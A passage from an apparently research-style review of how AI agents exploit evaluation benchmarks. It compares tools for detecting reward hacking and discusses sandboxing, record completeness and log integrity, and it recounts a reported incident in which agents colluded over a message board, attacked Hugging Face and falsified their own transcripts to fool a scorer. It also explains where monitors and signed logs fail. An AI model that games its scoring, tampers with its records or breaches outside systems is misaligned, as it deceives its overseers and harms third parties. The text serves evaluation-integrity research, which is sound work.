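Zheng and colleagues tested both tools on exploits that annotators had identified in recorded runs. They left out steps that nobody could have seen in the task's files. Each tool read the same files in five separate trials, with the same model. Full-chain recall is the share of known exploits for which a tool recovered the complete sequence of breaches. For same-vector recall, a tool must name both the type of breach and the channel that the exploit used. The table combines the findings of all five trials, with the average for a single trial in brackets. ClawsBench tests office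 assistants in simulated workspaces.

| Benchmark | Full chain, BenchJack | Full chain, BenchShield | Same vector, BenchJack | Same vector, BenchShield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 25% (25%) | 88% (73%) | 27% (21%) | 67% (61%) |
| ClawsBench | 94% (94%) | 100% (95%) | 56% (28%) | 78% (69%) |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | 23% (19%) | 77% (66%) | 16% (14%) | 43% (29%) |

BenchShield leads in every comparison, and on Terminal-Bench 3 it cost less, at $2.05 per task against $5.91. On ClawsBench the single-trial averages for full chains are almost the same, probably because its twelve tasks are variants of one environment and the same weakness recurs. The same-vector figures matter more to someone repairing a task. On Terminal-Bench 3, a single BenchShield audit had a same-vector recall of 29%, and five audits together still missed more than half.

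A more serious gap is that the comparison doesn't report precision. A tool that flagged every type of breach on every task would recover every full chain but be useless. BenchShield flags more types of breach per task than BenchJack, so without a count of false alarms, a reader can't tell how much of its lead comes from better analysis and how much from flagging more.

The terms of the comparison also favoured BenchShield somewhat. Zheng and colleagues switched off BenchJack's exploit construction, the stage that proves its findings, and translated its remaining output into BenchShield's seven dimensions. They fixed the translation rules before scoring, and the people who applied them worked blind, but most of BenchJack's findings were too general to match any specific breach and earned no credit. With exploit construction switched on, BenchJack had broken more than 90% of SkillsBench tasks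 in Wang and colleagues' audit. The two results are compatible because a single general weakness is enough to break a benchmark, and real agents may have exploited a different one.

### Closing routes with isolation

A stronger sandbox can block many exploits without anyone having to find each one. Zheng and colleagues worked out which recorded exploits each of six common protective measures would have prevented on its own. The exploits covered 178 task packages. They counted a package as fixed for a given type of exploit only if the measure blocked every recorded exploit of that type.

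Running the outcome procedure in a separate environment was by far the most effective measure, removing 82 to 95% of the exposed packages on each of I1 to I4. Hiding the test files until scoring achieved most of this benefit on I1, so most answer leaks came from files left where the agent could read them. Running the agent as an ordinary user removed about half of the exposure on I1 and I2, and making the task files read-only removed a third on I2. Restricting the agent's system calls and privileges removed only 2%, as did blocking outbound network access.

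No measure changed I5 or I7, because both depend on how the outcome procedure handles its input. A test script that records a crash as a pass will do so in any container, and a perfectly isolated scorer will still accept copied answers.

The figure for network blocking is low because most exploits in this collection were local. The network matters much more elsewhere. Shao and colleagues found score-relevant shortcuts in 331 of 494 Frontier Science runs, most of which had retrieved and transcribed the source paper. In a robotics task that Luo and colleagues repaired, three models had downloaded the answer from different websites, so blocking individual addresses would not have worked. After Luo and colleagues cut off the network, one of nine new attempts passed, and its solution was legitimate.

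Another reason to be cautious about the 82 to 95% is that Zheng and colleagues reasoned about past exploits, whose authors had no need to look for another way. When Luo and colleagues blocked access to a protected file through a project's version history, a replay of the recorded exploit failed, but a second copy of the protected content was still in the container, and one of seven new attempts read it. Wang and colleagues saw the same thing on a larger scale. After one round of patches, nearly all of BenchJack's original exploits stopped working, but when they ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. A separate environment should hold up better than a patch to a single file because it removes access to a whole class of resources, but measuring how much better would require new runs.

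### Why the package cannot settle the question

The weaknesses that BenchJack's audit found in those ten benchmarks do not show that a particular agent exploited them, since an agent could have solved every task without exploiting them. Even reading protected material may not prove that the material helped the agent. Shao and colleagues checked HackDetect on 21 human-labelled runs, some of them from agents that had read a held-out file but not used it in their submission. The tool matched all 21 labels and did not count those runs as misleading. BenchShield's stricter rule could still count such a read as a violation, but only with evidence from the run.

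A clean package also doesn't show that the agent stayed within the boundary. An audit can miss routes, and some relevant facts don't exist until the agent starts work, including the contents of the files it writes, the addresses it contacts, what those addresses return, and any crash during scoring. Other weaknesses lie outside the package, as in the Civilization task. A strong sandbox reduces the ways an agent could cross the boundary but doesn't eliminate them, as the Lean and record-matching runs showed.

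Exploits also often begin too late in a run for an inspection of the package to detect them. In Zheng and colleagues' collection, the median first attempt came 60% of the way through the run, after the agent had done legitimate work on the task, and the median first success came at 76%. Inspecting only the starting files would have revealed the opportunity in many of these runs, but not which agents would take it.

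## What transcripts and infrastructure records can show

To find out whether an agent took an open route, a reviewer needs records from the run, including the transcript and infrastructure records. Infrastructure records come from the host, the network or the harness and are outside the agent's control. *AgentSight* (2025), which presents a monitoring tool for agents, explains why neither kind is enough alone. Software that traces the agent application misses what other processes on the machine do, while monitoring system calls captures those actions but can't show whether their purpose is harmless or malicious.

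### What each record can answer

| Record | Boundary question it can answer | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | Which commands did the agent issue, and what reasons did it give? | What the commands changed on the machine, and whether the score depended on them |
| File and process events | Which process read or changed a protected file? | Why it did so, and who wrote the code it was running |
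| Network log | Which outside addresses did the sandbox contact, and when? | What the agent did with the replies |
| Inputs to the outcome procedure | Did the tests load anything except the declared deliverables? | How the agent produced those deliverables |
| Origin of the reward | Did the score come from the outcome procedure's own output? | Whether the work deserved that score |
| Final artifact | Does the submitted file contain an exploit? | How the agent arrived at an ordinary-looking answer |

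In the telecom record-matching task, the first three records could distinguish the copying run from the honest one. For the copying run, they would contain the download command, the new label files in the workspace and the request to the public repository. The other three would look the same for both runs, because the tests loaded one declared file, found correct clusters and wrote the reward themselves. In the Lean run, a network log would have added nothing, because the evidence was in the submitted patch, which contained the debugging option that disabled the proof check.

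Even complete records of file and process events can lead investigators to blame the wrong party. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in which an agent had to write a program to make a simulated two-legged robot walk, jump and run. The submitted program included a function that rewrote the robot's model file, reducing its masses to almost nothing and removing the damping from its joints, so that nearly any movement would pass the physics checks. The agent did not change the model file during its own phase of the run. The file changed when the tests ran the agent's program, so even a perfect log of system calls would list the test process as responsible. The evidence against the agent was in the submitted code and its edit history, which included a revision correcting a file path so that the function could find the model during scoring.

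The final artifact is more useful when evaluators can test it in a way the agent didn't expect. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark of cheating on programming tasks, found no outright hack that passed all the test cases on clearly specified problems, and suggests held-out tests as a low-effort first filter. It also found hacks that an audit of passing runs would miss, because those runs failed some of the visible tests. Held-out tests wouldn't help with the copied clusters, though.

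Some of the evidence comes from outside the records of the run. The annotators who labelled Zheng and colleagues' collection also used the tests' source code, which shows which attempts could have affected the score, and the task's configuration, which shows whether the opportunity existed.

*ProtoArena* (Miao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows how an evaluator can collect such evidence independently. In this benchmark, agents attack network protocols on a controlled test system. Monitors outside the agent's workspace capture traffic and service logs, and label them with their source, time and run. A program checks events and limits against fixed rules, and a language model interprets the rest. The monitors also record which parts of a log the agent could have written, such as the contents of a packet it sent. The benchmark uses these records to decide whether an attack succeeded within its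 authorised scope, but they could also support a boundary attestation.

### Checking a run as its records arrive

BenchShield takes the records of a run in order and processes each one as follows:

1. It pins the record, which means freezing its contents so that any later verdict refers to fixed evidence.
2. It classifies the record with the help of the task binding. The copying agent's download, for example, would become Expose(labels, agent).
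3. If it can't recognise a record that might affect the reward, it stops and returns Inconclusive.
4. If the record is one of the six structural events, it updates the state of the run and checks the new state against conditions I1 to I6. A forbidden state ends the check.
5. It attaches any other record to the current state as supporting evidence.
6. If the record raises a question of meaning, it sends the relevant slice of evidence to an auditor, a language model with one narrow question to answer.

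After the last record, BenchShield computes a structural result, checks that the auditors' labels are valid and combines the two into a verdict.

BenchShield needs a running state because many exploits consist of steps that look ordinary one at a time. For example, an agent may write to a file, and the harness may later read a score from a file. If both use the same file, the agent has supplied its own reward. Checking records as they arrive also lets it block a forbidden step before the tests run or the reward is issued.

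Two of the six auditors read the task package, and three read different parts of the run: the handoff and test inputs, the deliverables, and the outside resources the agent used. The sixth combines these views to look for whole exploits. BenchShield assumes that a problem lies with the task unless an auditor finds positive evidence against the agent. In the robot run, the deliverable auditor supplied that evidence, and without it the verdict would have been Inconclusive.

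BenchShield's "infrastructure-side evidence" relies partly on the same data as the transcript. The agent edits files and runs shell commands inside the container, where BenchShield's recorder can't observe them. BenchShield instead reconstructs these actions from the stream of tool calls, which is also the core of a transcript. A parser picks out the files and network addresses in each command. If it can't resolve part of a command, it marks that part as opaque, and the checker does not treat it as safe. This method doesn't cover programs that open raw network sockets.

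BenchShield's independent evidence is strongest for scoring, where the harness itself supplies the test inputs and reads the reward. To determine whether the agent downloaded the labels, BenchShield relies largely on the text of the agent's commands. This is a serious limit on what it can show about containment. AISI discovered its agents' attacks through unusual traffic leaving the network, which a command parser could have missed. An attestation about the agent's contact with the outside world therefore needs a network log from the host.

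### A corpus of exploits

To study how exploits develop, Zheng and colleagues selected 456 runs with complete files from more than 31,000 public runs on Terminal-Bench 3, SkillsBench and ClawsBench. The person who contributed a run proposed a label, three annotators reviewed it independently, and the team settled disagreements. They did not rely on the benchmarks' own labels, because benchmarks disagree about whether a failed or abandoned exploit counts.

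Reward hacking, meaning an attempt to raise the score by exploiting the evaluation instead of doing the task, appeared in 314 of the 456 runs (69%). These runs were selected, so the percentage can't be applied to agent runs in general. For example, the collection includes 55 of the 23,648 SkillsBench runs, and 48 of those 55 contain reward hacking. That is 87% of the selected runs but only 0.2% of all SkillsBench runs. The true rate on SkillsBench could be much higher than 0.2%, since nobody adjudicated the other runs, but the collection can't be used to estimate it.

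The collection is better evidence about timing. The median first attempt came 60% of the way through a run and the median first success came at 76%, though agents often began exploring much earlier. The gap between the medians does not measure the typical delay from attempt to success, because the first median also includes exploits that never succeeded.

An inspection before the run cannot catch this activity, and a check made only at the end shows only what the agent left behind. An agent can delete a downloaded file before then. A record that covers only the first half of a run would miss more than half of first attempts. The early exploration gives a live monitor some warning, but agents doing honest work also start by exploring the workspace.

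Zheng and colleagues report that ordinary benchmark logs linked almost none of the attempts to the reward. For instance, a transcript might show an agent editing a test file without showing whether the scorer loaded that file.

### How well BenchShield separated exposure from use

Zheng and colleagues then tested whether BenchShield could distinguish an agent that used a weakness from one that worked honestly when the weakness was present. They chose 60 tasks where inspecting the package couldn't settle the matter, and planned three runs of each. Of these 180 runs, 36 were impossible or wouldn't start, which left 144.

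| Type of run | Checked | VectorExposed | AgentViolation | Inconclusive | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, safe | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 34 of 34 |
| Honest, with an exposed route | 0 | 37 | 3 | 10 | 37 of 50 |
| Exploit | 0 | 2 | 50 | 8 | 50 of 60 |

BenchShield gave a verdict on 126 of 144 runs (87.5%) and returned Inconclusive on the other 18. The 96.0% accuracy that Zheng and colleagues report covers only those 126 verdicts, of which 121 were right. Across all 144 runs, BenchShield reached the right verdict 84% of the time. Abstaining is often the right response to poor evidence, but it leaves anyone who needs an attestation for a particular run without one.

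BenchShield wrongly reported a violation in 3 of 50 honest runs on tasks with an exposed route. It returned VectorExposed for 2 exploits, so it reported no violation by the agent in those runs. The headline claim that no exploit received Checked is true, but it doesn't mean that BenchShield caught every exploit it gave a verdict on.

The set-up made some of the runs easier to judge than ordinary ones would be. For the honest, safe runs, the researchers executed the task author's reference solution, so no model was choosing what to do. For the exploits, they replayed the tool calls of known exploits from their collection. Only the honest runs with an exposed route used a live agent, and that agent was guided towards the intended solution. Excluding the scripted reference solutions, BenchShield was right on 87 of 110 runs, or 79%. The test is good evidence that the method can recognise known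 exploits when it has the right records, but weaker evidence of how well it would judge an agent that invents a new route or comes close to the boundary in good faith.

The structural check takes under two minutes and needs no language model, so an evaluator could run it on every submission. The full procedure, including the auditors, costs $5 to $10 per run.

### The transcript-only comparison

Zheng and colleagues compare BenchShield with a language model that received only the task, the transcript and the outcome. The model labelled each run as reward hacking or not in three trials, and was right 36.4% of the time. Its majority vote across the trials missed 65% of the exploits and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the runs without exploits. They conclude that a transcript alone doesn't contain enough information to detect reward hacking reliably.

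The detector's accuracy was too low to support that conclusion. It flagged honest runs more often than exploits and was right only about 36% of the time, compared with about 50% for a coin toss. Reversing every answer would have made it right about 64% of the time. Unless the sample was unlucky, the transcripts contained information related to the correct labels, but the detector interpreted it backwards. One possible reason is that the detector and the annotators defined reward hacking differently. The annotators applied a shared specification for cases such as failed attempts, and a model without that specification would have to guess how to classify them.

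The sample is also small. Zheng and colleagues describe it as 40 reward-hacking and non-reward-hacking trajectories from 26 tasks, which could mean 40 in total or 40 of each kind. A total of 40 can't produce both error rates, but 40 of each kind would, with 26 missed exploits and 25 false accusations. Even with 80 runs, several would share a task, so they would provide less independent evidence than 80 runs on separate tasks.

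The 96% and 36% figures also aren't directly comparable. The detector had to answer yes or no on every run, while the 96% excludes runs on which BenchShield abstained, and the two systems judged different sets of runs. Besides the extra records, BenchShield had a task binding, a prior analysis of the package and six specialised auditors, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference came from the records.

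*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a general problem with audits of agents, which is that a low score can result from either a thin record or a weak method. The benchmark includes 376 recorded runs from SWE-Gym, a collection of software-repair tasks, and tests how well each method can identify the failed runs from the finished records. Performance is measured by AUC, the probability that a method ranks a randomly chosen failed run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the methods ranged from 0.319 to 0.850. This test involved task failures rather than boundary violations, but the spread shows that a bad result from one method is weak evidence about what the record contains.

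Other researchers have had much more success with transcripts. In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) gave a language model 3,632 runs containing hacks and 2,352 legitimate ones, and asked it to score how suspicious each was. When the model saw full transcripts, its scores had an AUC of 0.97. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of legitimate runs, it caught 82% of the hacks.

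They then rewrote the agents' reasoning to take out explicit mentions of hacking, and the share of hacks caught at the same threshold fell to 62%. When they removed all of the agents' commentary and kept only the tool calls and results, it fell to 44%. The AUC was still 0.92, but a reviewer who could tolerate only 5% false alarms would miss more than half of the hacks.

*Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) found a larger drop with a small model trained on runs from the same dataset. Without the agents' written reasoning, the model's AUC fell to 0.62. Part of that drop may come from testing the model on a kind of input it had not trained on. Still, both results suggest that transcript detectors rely heavily on agents' explanations of what they are doing, which an agent could leave out.

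The high scores in *Terminal Wrench* also need some discounting. Bercovich and colleagues prompted the agents to look for ways around the tests, so these hacks may be more blatant than spontaneous ones. A language model also did much of the labelling from the transcripts, so an exploit that left no sign there would probably not have been labelled a hack.

Some of the remaining errors come from how models read the evidence. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026) found that language models missed hacks in transcripts because they gave too much weight to a user's agreement with the agent, trusted agents that appeared self-aware, and dismissed hollow solutions as poor engineering. Comparing the agent's behaviour with a possible legitimate solution helped. The models unanimously flagged only 3.5% of the benign runs. Unanimity is a much stricter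 standard than the majority vote in Zheng and colleagues' test, but the contrast with their 62.5% is another reason not to treat their detector as typical.

Transcripts are therefore a good place to look for exploits, and Zheng and colleagues accept that auditing them can find violations at scale. The better argument for infrastructure records, which doesn't depend on the 36% figure, is that a transcript usually doesn't list the files the tests loaded or show where the harness read the reward from, and even a better reader can't recover facts that nobody recorded.

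### When part of the record is missing

Removing screenshots can change the verdict on a run, even when the agent's reasoning and actions are still available. In their audit of 150 failed computer-use runs, Dong and colleagues asked two language models to judge each run with and without screenshots. Removing the screenshots changed 12 of one model's verdicts and 13 of the other's. With screenshots, the models found 14 and 10 cases in which the benchmark had wrongly rejected acceptable work. Without them, they found 8 and 6.

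The benchmark had marked every run in that audit as a failure, so the experiment shows how missing screenshots hide wrongful failures, but not how often they would hide wrongful passes. A screenshot also wouldn't help much with the telecom task, where everything happened on a command line. The records an evaluator should keep depend on where the agent's actions have their effects.

Solozobov (2026), in *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence*, proposes a way to measure such gaps. His question is whether the surviving evidence is enough to reconstruct the decision that a safety claim depends on. He divides that evidence into eight properties, including what the agent did, what permission it had, what a monitor could see and who was responsible. Each property $p$ has a fixed set of required elements $R_p$, and its score is the proportion that the record contains and ties to the decision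 in question:

$$r_p = \frac{|\text{present}(p)|}{|R_p|}.$$

For permission, the four elements are the action requested, the decision to allow or block it, the rule applied, and the person or body whose authority the permission rested on. A log that contains only the action and the decision scores 0.5. The overall score is the lowest $r_p$ among the properties the claim requires. Solozobov prefers the minimum to an average because a thousand well-logged commands can't make up for a missing permission record.

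The software he has released is simpler. It scores each of twelve fields 1 for present, 0.5 for partial or 0 for missing, and takes the average. He applied it to four inputs. A public coding session and a public web-research run both scored 0.458, a log from AISI's Inspect evaluation software scored 0.667, and an example he built by hand scored 0.833. None received the top verdict, "sufficient for named decision".

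The two runs that scored 0.458 illustrate his objection to averages, because they got the same score with different gaps in their evidence. The coding session had no identified scorer or monitor, while the web-research run had a scorer but an incomplete record of messages and tool calls. Even 0.458 is too high for the coding session, because only one of its three fields marked as present came from the session's own record. The operator supplied another when scoring the session, and the third was the software's own statement of what remained uncertain.

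Solozobov also asked whether the records would allow a counterfactual replay, in which researchers rerun a decision with something changed, such as the agent's permissions. None of the four inputs met the conditions that his software checks. Counterfactual replay is more demanding than BenchShield's rechecking of stored records. An attestation about what happened in a past run doesn't need it, but an explanation of why the agent acted as it did might.

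Four inputs, one of them artificial, are too few to show how complete evaluation records usually are. Solozobov chose the required elements himself and hasn't validated them. The useful parts of his proposed boundary attestation are the minimum rule and the option to answer "insufficient evidence", because both prevent a large volume of logs from substituting for the one record that matters. But the score measures only whether a record is present, so a forged log could score as well as a genuine one.

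## Whether the record itself can be trusted

Before relying on a log, a reader needs to know that nobody has changed it (integrity), that it comes from the stated source (origin), and that the events in it happened as described (truth). Cryptography is good at establishing integrity and origin, but it provides almost no evidence that the events happened as described. Readers can easily forget this because words like "signed" and "verified" sound as if they cover all three.

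### What the cryptographic tools prove

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, called a hash, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different hash. With a modern function such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a transcript's hash matches one the reader obtained earlier, the transcript hasn't changed since that earlier hash was computed. The hash doesn't show who wrote the transcript, and anyone who can replace both the transcript and the stored hash can hide a change.

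In a hash chain, each entry includes the hash of the one before, so changing an early entry breaks the next link unless the forger recomputes every later hash. An intact chain proves that the entries and their order still match the final hash.

A digital signature adds evidence of origin. The signer creates it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. A valid signature proves that someone holding the private key signed exactly those bytes, but that person could be the key's owner or someone who stole it.

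To issue a trusted timestamp, an outside authority signs the record's hash together with the current time. This proves that the record existed by that time, if the authority is honest and its clock is right. An operator could still invent a log a week after the run and get a genuine timestamp for it, although the date would show the delay.

The in-toto framework documents the steps in building and testing software. An in-toto statement identifies files by their hashes and attaches a claim about them, such as that they passed a test. A signed statement proves that the signer made that claim about those exact files. An evaluator could use one to tie a verdict to a particular transcript, but the verdict would be only as reliable as the evaluator.

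Remote attestation is a way to check the software that produces a record. It relies on a trusted execution environment, an area of a computer that the hardware isolates even from the operating system. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains that the processor signs a report on the software in this area, using a key that traces back to the manufacturer. A successful check is evidence that the approved software started on genuine protected hardware. That evidence depends on the hardware having no exploitable flaw, on the manufacturer's key infrastructure, and on an up-to-date list of approved software.

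### A false log that passes every check

Suppose a harness logs the copying run of the telecom task in three entries. In $r_1$ the agent reads the billing records, in $r_2$ it downloads the labels, and in $r_3$ it writes the clusters. Starting from a fixed value $h_0$, the harness computes

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, r_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $\|$ joins two pieces of text. It then signs $h_3$.

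If somebody later changes $r_2$ to "reads the documentation", recomputing the chain gives a different $h_2$ and therefore a different $h_3$, which doesn't match the signature. But if the harness had logged "reads the documentation" in the first place, or had never logged the download, it would still have computed and signed a consistent chain.

| Case | Entries in the log | Chain and signature | Matches the run? |
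|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate log | Reads records, downloads labels, writes clusters | Valid | Yes |
| Entry changed after signing | Reads records, reads documentation, writes clusters | Broken | No |
| Download never logged | Reads records, writes clusters | Valid | No |
| Download logged falsely | Reads records, reads documentation, writes clusters | Valid | No |

*The evidence.\* Family* (Msebenzi, 2026) proposes a format for logging agents' actions in which each record carries a signature and the hash of the previous record. It is an individual's Internet-Draft, a proposal rather than a standard, and expires in January 2027. The draft also requires operators to log blocked and failed actions, so a compliant log would preserve evidence of attempts.

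According to the draft, the operator signs its own records, so a reader can detect later changes but not dishonesty at the time of signing. The operator also supplies the timestamps, and a verifier checks only that they don't go backwards by more than a set tolerance. An operator who controls every copy can produce two valid chains that disagree about the same session, and someone who has only one chain can't detect the conflict. Msebenzi suggests publishing the latest hash in a public log, which would expose a later switch between chains but wouldn't show that the original account was true.

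The draft requires that the removal of any record be detectable from the records alone, but the chain doesn't reveal entries cut from the end, because the remaining links still match. A signed closing count would reveal the cut, but the draft makes that count optional. Agents' exploits often succeed late in an evaluation run, so the missing entries could be the ones that show an exploit.

### The components a reader has to trust

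The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for an attestation to be reliable. Zheng and colleagues give two slightly different lists of these components for BenchShield, one in their threat model and one in their discussion. The table combines the lists and adds, for each component, an example of what could happen if it failed.

| Trusted component | Its job | What a failure could do |
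|---|---|---|
| Host, operating system and container runtime | Run the sandbox and enforce permissions | The agent can write to a file that the system reports as read-only |
| Binding validator | Check the task author's declaration | A forbidden resource counts as permitted |
| Graph and configuration checkers | Look for exposed routes before the run | A flawed task looks sound |
| Evidence recorder | Capture events during the run | A forbidden event leaves no entry |
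| Trace classifier | Assign each entry an event type | A download of the labels counts as ordinary web traffic |
| Lifecycle enforcer | Track the state of the run and apply the rules | A forbidden state goes unnoticed |
| Outcome isolator and runtime for the outcome procedure | Keep scoring out of the agent's control | The agent alters its own result |
| Claim engine | Turn the findings into a verdict | A run with a recorded violation receives Checked |

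If one component fails, the others can't be relied on to make up for it. If the recorder misses the download, a flawless claim engine can still return Checked, and the signature will then protect the wrong verdict. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that bugs in these components can lead to incorrect Checked verdicts, and recommend keeping the components small, open to audit and adversarially tested. BenchShield's instrumentation is about 34,000 lines of code. Not all of that belongs to the trusted base, but a reader would want to know how much does.

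Zheng and colleagues leave the language-model auditors out of the base because their labels can't delete or rewrite structural events. But the labels can still decide a verdict. In the robot task, the finding against the agent depended on an auditor's label, so relying on that finding means relying on the model that produced the label.

### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified vulnerability and retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI meant to isolate the runs from each other. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes how about 1,200 agents found each other through a shared internal service for installing software and turned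 it into a message board. By 13 July the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of an internal research model, and the rest were GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents were stuck on impossible tasks. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified vulnerability. The agents soon worked out how to generate flags without a break-in, but they expected a scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for using the wrong method. They put much of their joint effort into deceiving this scorer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers.

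OpenAI had not set up a scorer that read transcripts, but the agents believed it had, and that was enough to give them a reason to tamper. This is a problem for anyone who wants to make attestations depend on transcripts. In the cases METR saw, the agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, never human readers.

METR confirms that some agents succeeded in falsifying parts of their own transcripts. It puts the share at roughly 7%, or at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol search every transcript for tampering and then followed up on the results. The search missed some cases, including one by the agent that founded the message board, so the true share is probably somewhat higher.

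Every falsification METR found was a small, obvious test. It found no agent that had falsified large parts of its transcript or successfully changed earlier entries. Subtler tampering would be harder to detect, and METR doesn't rule it out. However, it argues that if agents had progressed from small tests to erasing evidence of their actions, it should have found some intermediate cases.

The 7% can't be applied to agents in general, because OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and the transcripts came mainly from a search for those that had used the message board. At least 20% of the agents in this set showed a clear interest in falsifying their records, many more than managed to do it.

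### What the investigators could check

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. They began with about 80 transcripts, and OpenAI soon increased this to about 285.

On the second visit, they tested how much of the incident those transcripts covered. They took 15 messages about the attack from the board and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and put the coverage at about 30%. It then invited the investigators back and supplied more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them. They estimate that the final set captures a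 little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The message board was a second record of the same events, and comparing it with the transcripts exposed a gap that the transcripts alone might not have revealed. The transcripts can also be compared with Hugging Face's report that it cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and they support that date.

The investigators relied largely on OpenAI's word for where the records came from. They could request data but had no direct access to the company's systems. OpenAI stated that the transcripts were unredacted, and METR saw no sign that they weren't. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report, and it limited verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report notes otherwise.

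The integrity of the message board is also in some doubt, because agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it by the time OpenAI copied it on 20 July. METR thinks the agents probably didn't alter the board in any way that matters, but can't rule that out. If an outside party had held a timestamped hash of the board from 13 July, the investigators could have checked whether the entries up to that date had changed since.

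The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see a clock. In tests against known times, the median error was about 12 seconds and the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough for a general history of the incident, but not always for deciding which of two agents acted first.

The investigators' own tools are another weak point. The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. The model made errors that they didn't catch for some time, and it tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. METR noticed no lies in the model's analysis but isn't confident it would have detected any.

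None of this work helped stop the attack. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI didn't know about the breach until a week after it happened. An internal alert on 19 July led the company to find evidence against its own agents the next day.

### Keeping the log out of the agent's reach

One proposed safeguard is to store all logs where the agent can't reach them. The incident shows why this is worth doing. Agents often edited or deleted the logs they could reach inside their own containers, but this didn't affect the transcripts METR read, because OpenAI collected those separately.

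The same transcripts nevertheless contained the falsified entries. The external log came from the right source and stored the sandbox's entries unaltered, but those entries were already false when the log received them.

BenchShield's record could also be false, because it reconstructs file edits and shell commands from the agent's stream of tool calls. If the stream showed a harmless command while the agent was downloading the labels, BenchShield would log the harmless command. Its cautious handling of commands it can't parse wouldn't help, because it could parse the false one. Zheng and colleagues classify the agent and its workspace as untrusted, but they rely on the agent's side of the system for this part of the evidence.

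Moving the recorder into the sandbox would let it capture more, but would again expose it to tampering by the agent. It would be better for the host to monitor the sandbox's processes, files and network traffic directly and compare the results with the transcript. For the telecom task, a connection to the public repository in the network log would contradict a transcript that showed no download. The evaluator should then not conclude that the agent stayed within the boundary until someone has explained the difference.

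A network log misses anything that happens entirely inside the sandbox, and an agent that gains control of the layer where a monitor runs may also control the monitor's records. Complete transcripts are still useful in such cases. In the runs that METR examined, the transcripts showed the agents preparing for the falsification, so a reviewer could tell at what point to stop trusting them.

### Running evaluations in trusted hardware

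Trusted hardware can protect against the evaluator as well as the agent, because an outsider can confirm which program ran without trusting the evaluator's staff. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tried this with ordinary benchmarks, in which a model answers prompts but doesn't act as an agent. They ran a small Llama 3.1 model in an enclave, Amazon's version of a trusted execution environment. The attestation ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, so swapping any of them later would be detected.

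Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on a similar processor without one, and $0.12 on a graphics processor (GPU), the usual hardware for language models. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected processor and about 48 times as much as the GPU. The paper's figure of 21.7 times the GPU's cost corresponds to the processor without the enclave. The enclave was also about 110 times slower than the GPU. Schnabl and colleagues expect that GPUs with built-in protection could reduce the overhead to about five times, but they didn't test this.

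Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, ran a live agent in an enclave together with a guardrail, a program that screens what the agent receives and sends. The attestation works as follows:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the guardrail program as it loads.
2. The program computes a hash of the user's message and the agent's reply.
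3. The platform signs both hashes in one document.
4. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published program and the actual conversation.

In simulated attacks, this check caught every change to the guardrail's code, the signed document or the reply. Generating replies and running the guardrail took 25 to 38% longer than without the enclave, and each attestation added about a tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a basic one that could run the agent unprotected, mainly because the enclave needs more memory. These figures don't include protecting the language model, which ran outside the enclave through a commercial service.

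The signing step takes little time even when the hardware includes a GPU. *EnclaveX* (2026), a system that combines protected processors and GPUs, completed an attestation in about 1.18 seconds, about 1% longer than the hardware's native procedure. That time doesn't include running the model. Scale is a further problem, because the largest models run on many GPUs at once. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) cautions that trusted output from a single chip may not give auditors enough information.

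Proof that a program ran also doesn't show that it worked well. One guardrail that Jin and colleagues used recognised only 54% of unsafe content, and its attestations would be valid even when it missed something. Attesting BenchShield could likewise show that the approved checker ran, but not that the checker was right or that its evidence was true.

Agent benchmarks pose a special difficulty because the agent needs to run commands. Jin and colleagues warn that an agent able to run arbitrary commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail while the attestation still looked valid. They suggest restricting the agent's developer to supplying text prompts instead of executable code, but that doesn't help when the task itself requires a command line. The evaluator would then have to put the command line in a separate sandbox, and the attested recorder would have to observe that sandbox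 without relying on the agent's account.

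## Showing that something did not happen

One line in a trustworthy log can prove that an agent crossed its boundary, but no single line can prove that it didn't. A boundary attestation is a claim that something did not happen, and a sceptic could object to it as follows:

1. An agent stayed within its boundary only if it made no forbidden crossing at any point in the run.
2. A log with no crossing in it shows that there was none only if the evaluator watched every route by which the agent could have crossed.
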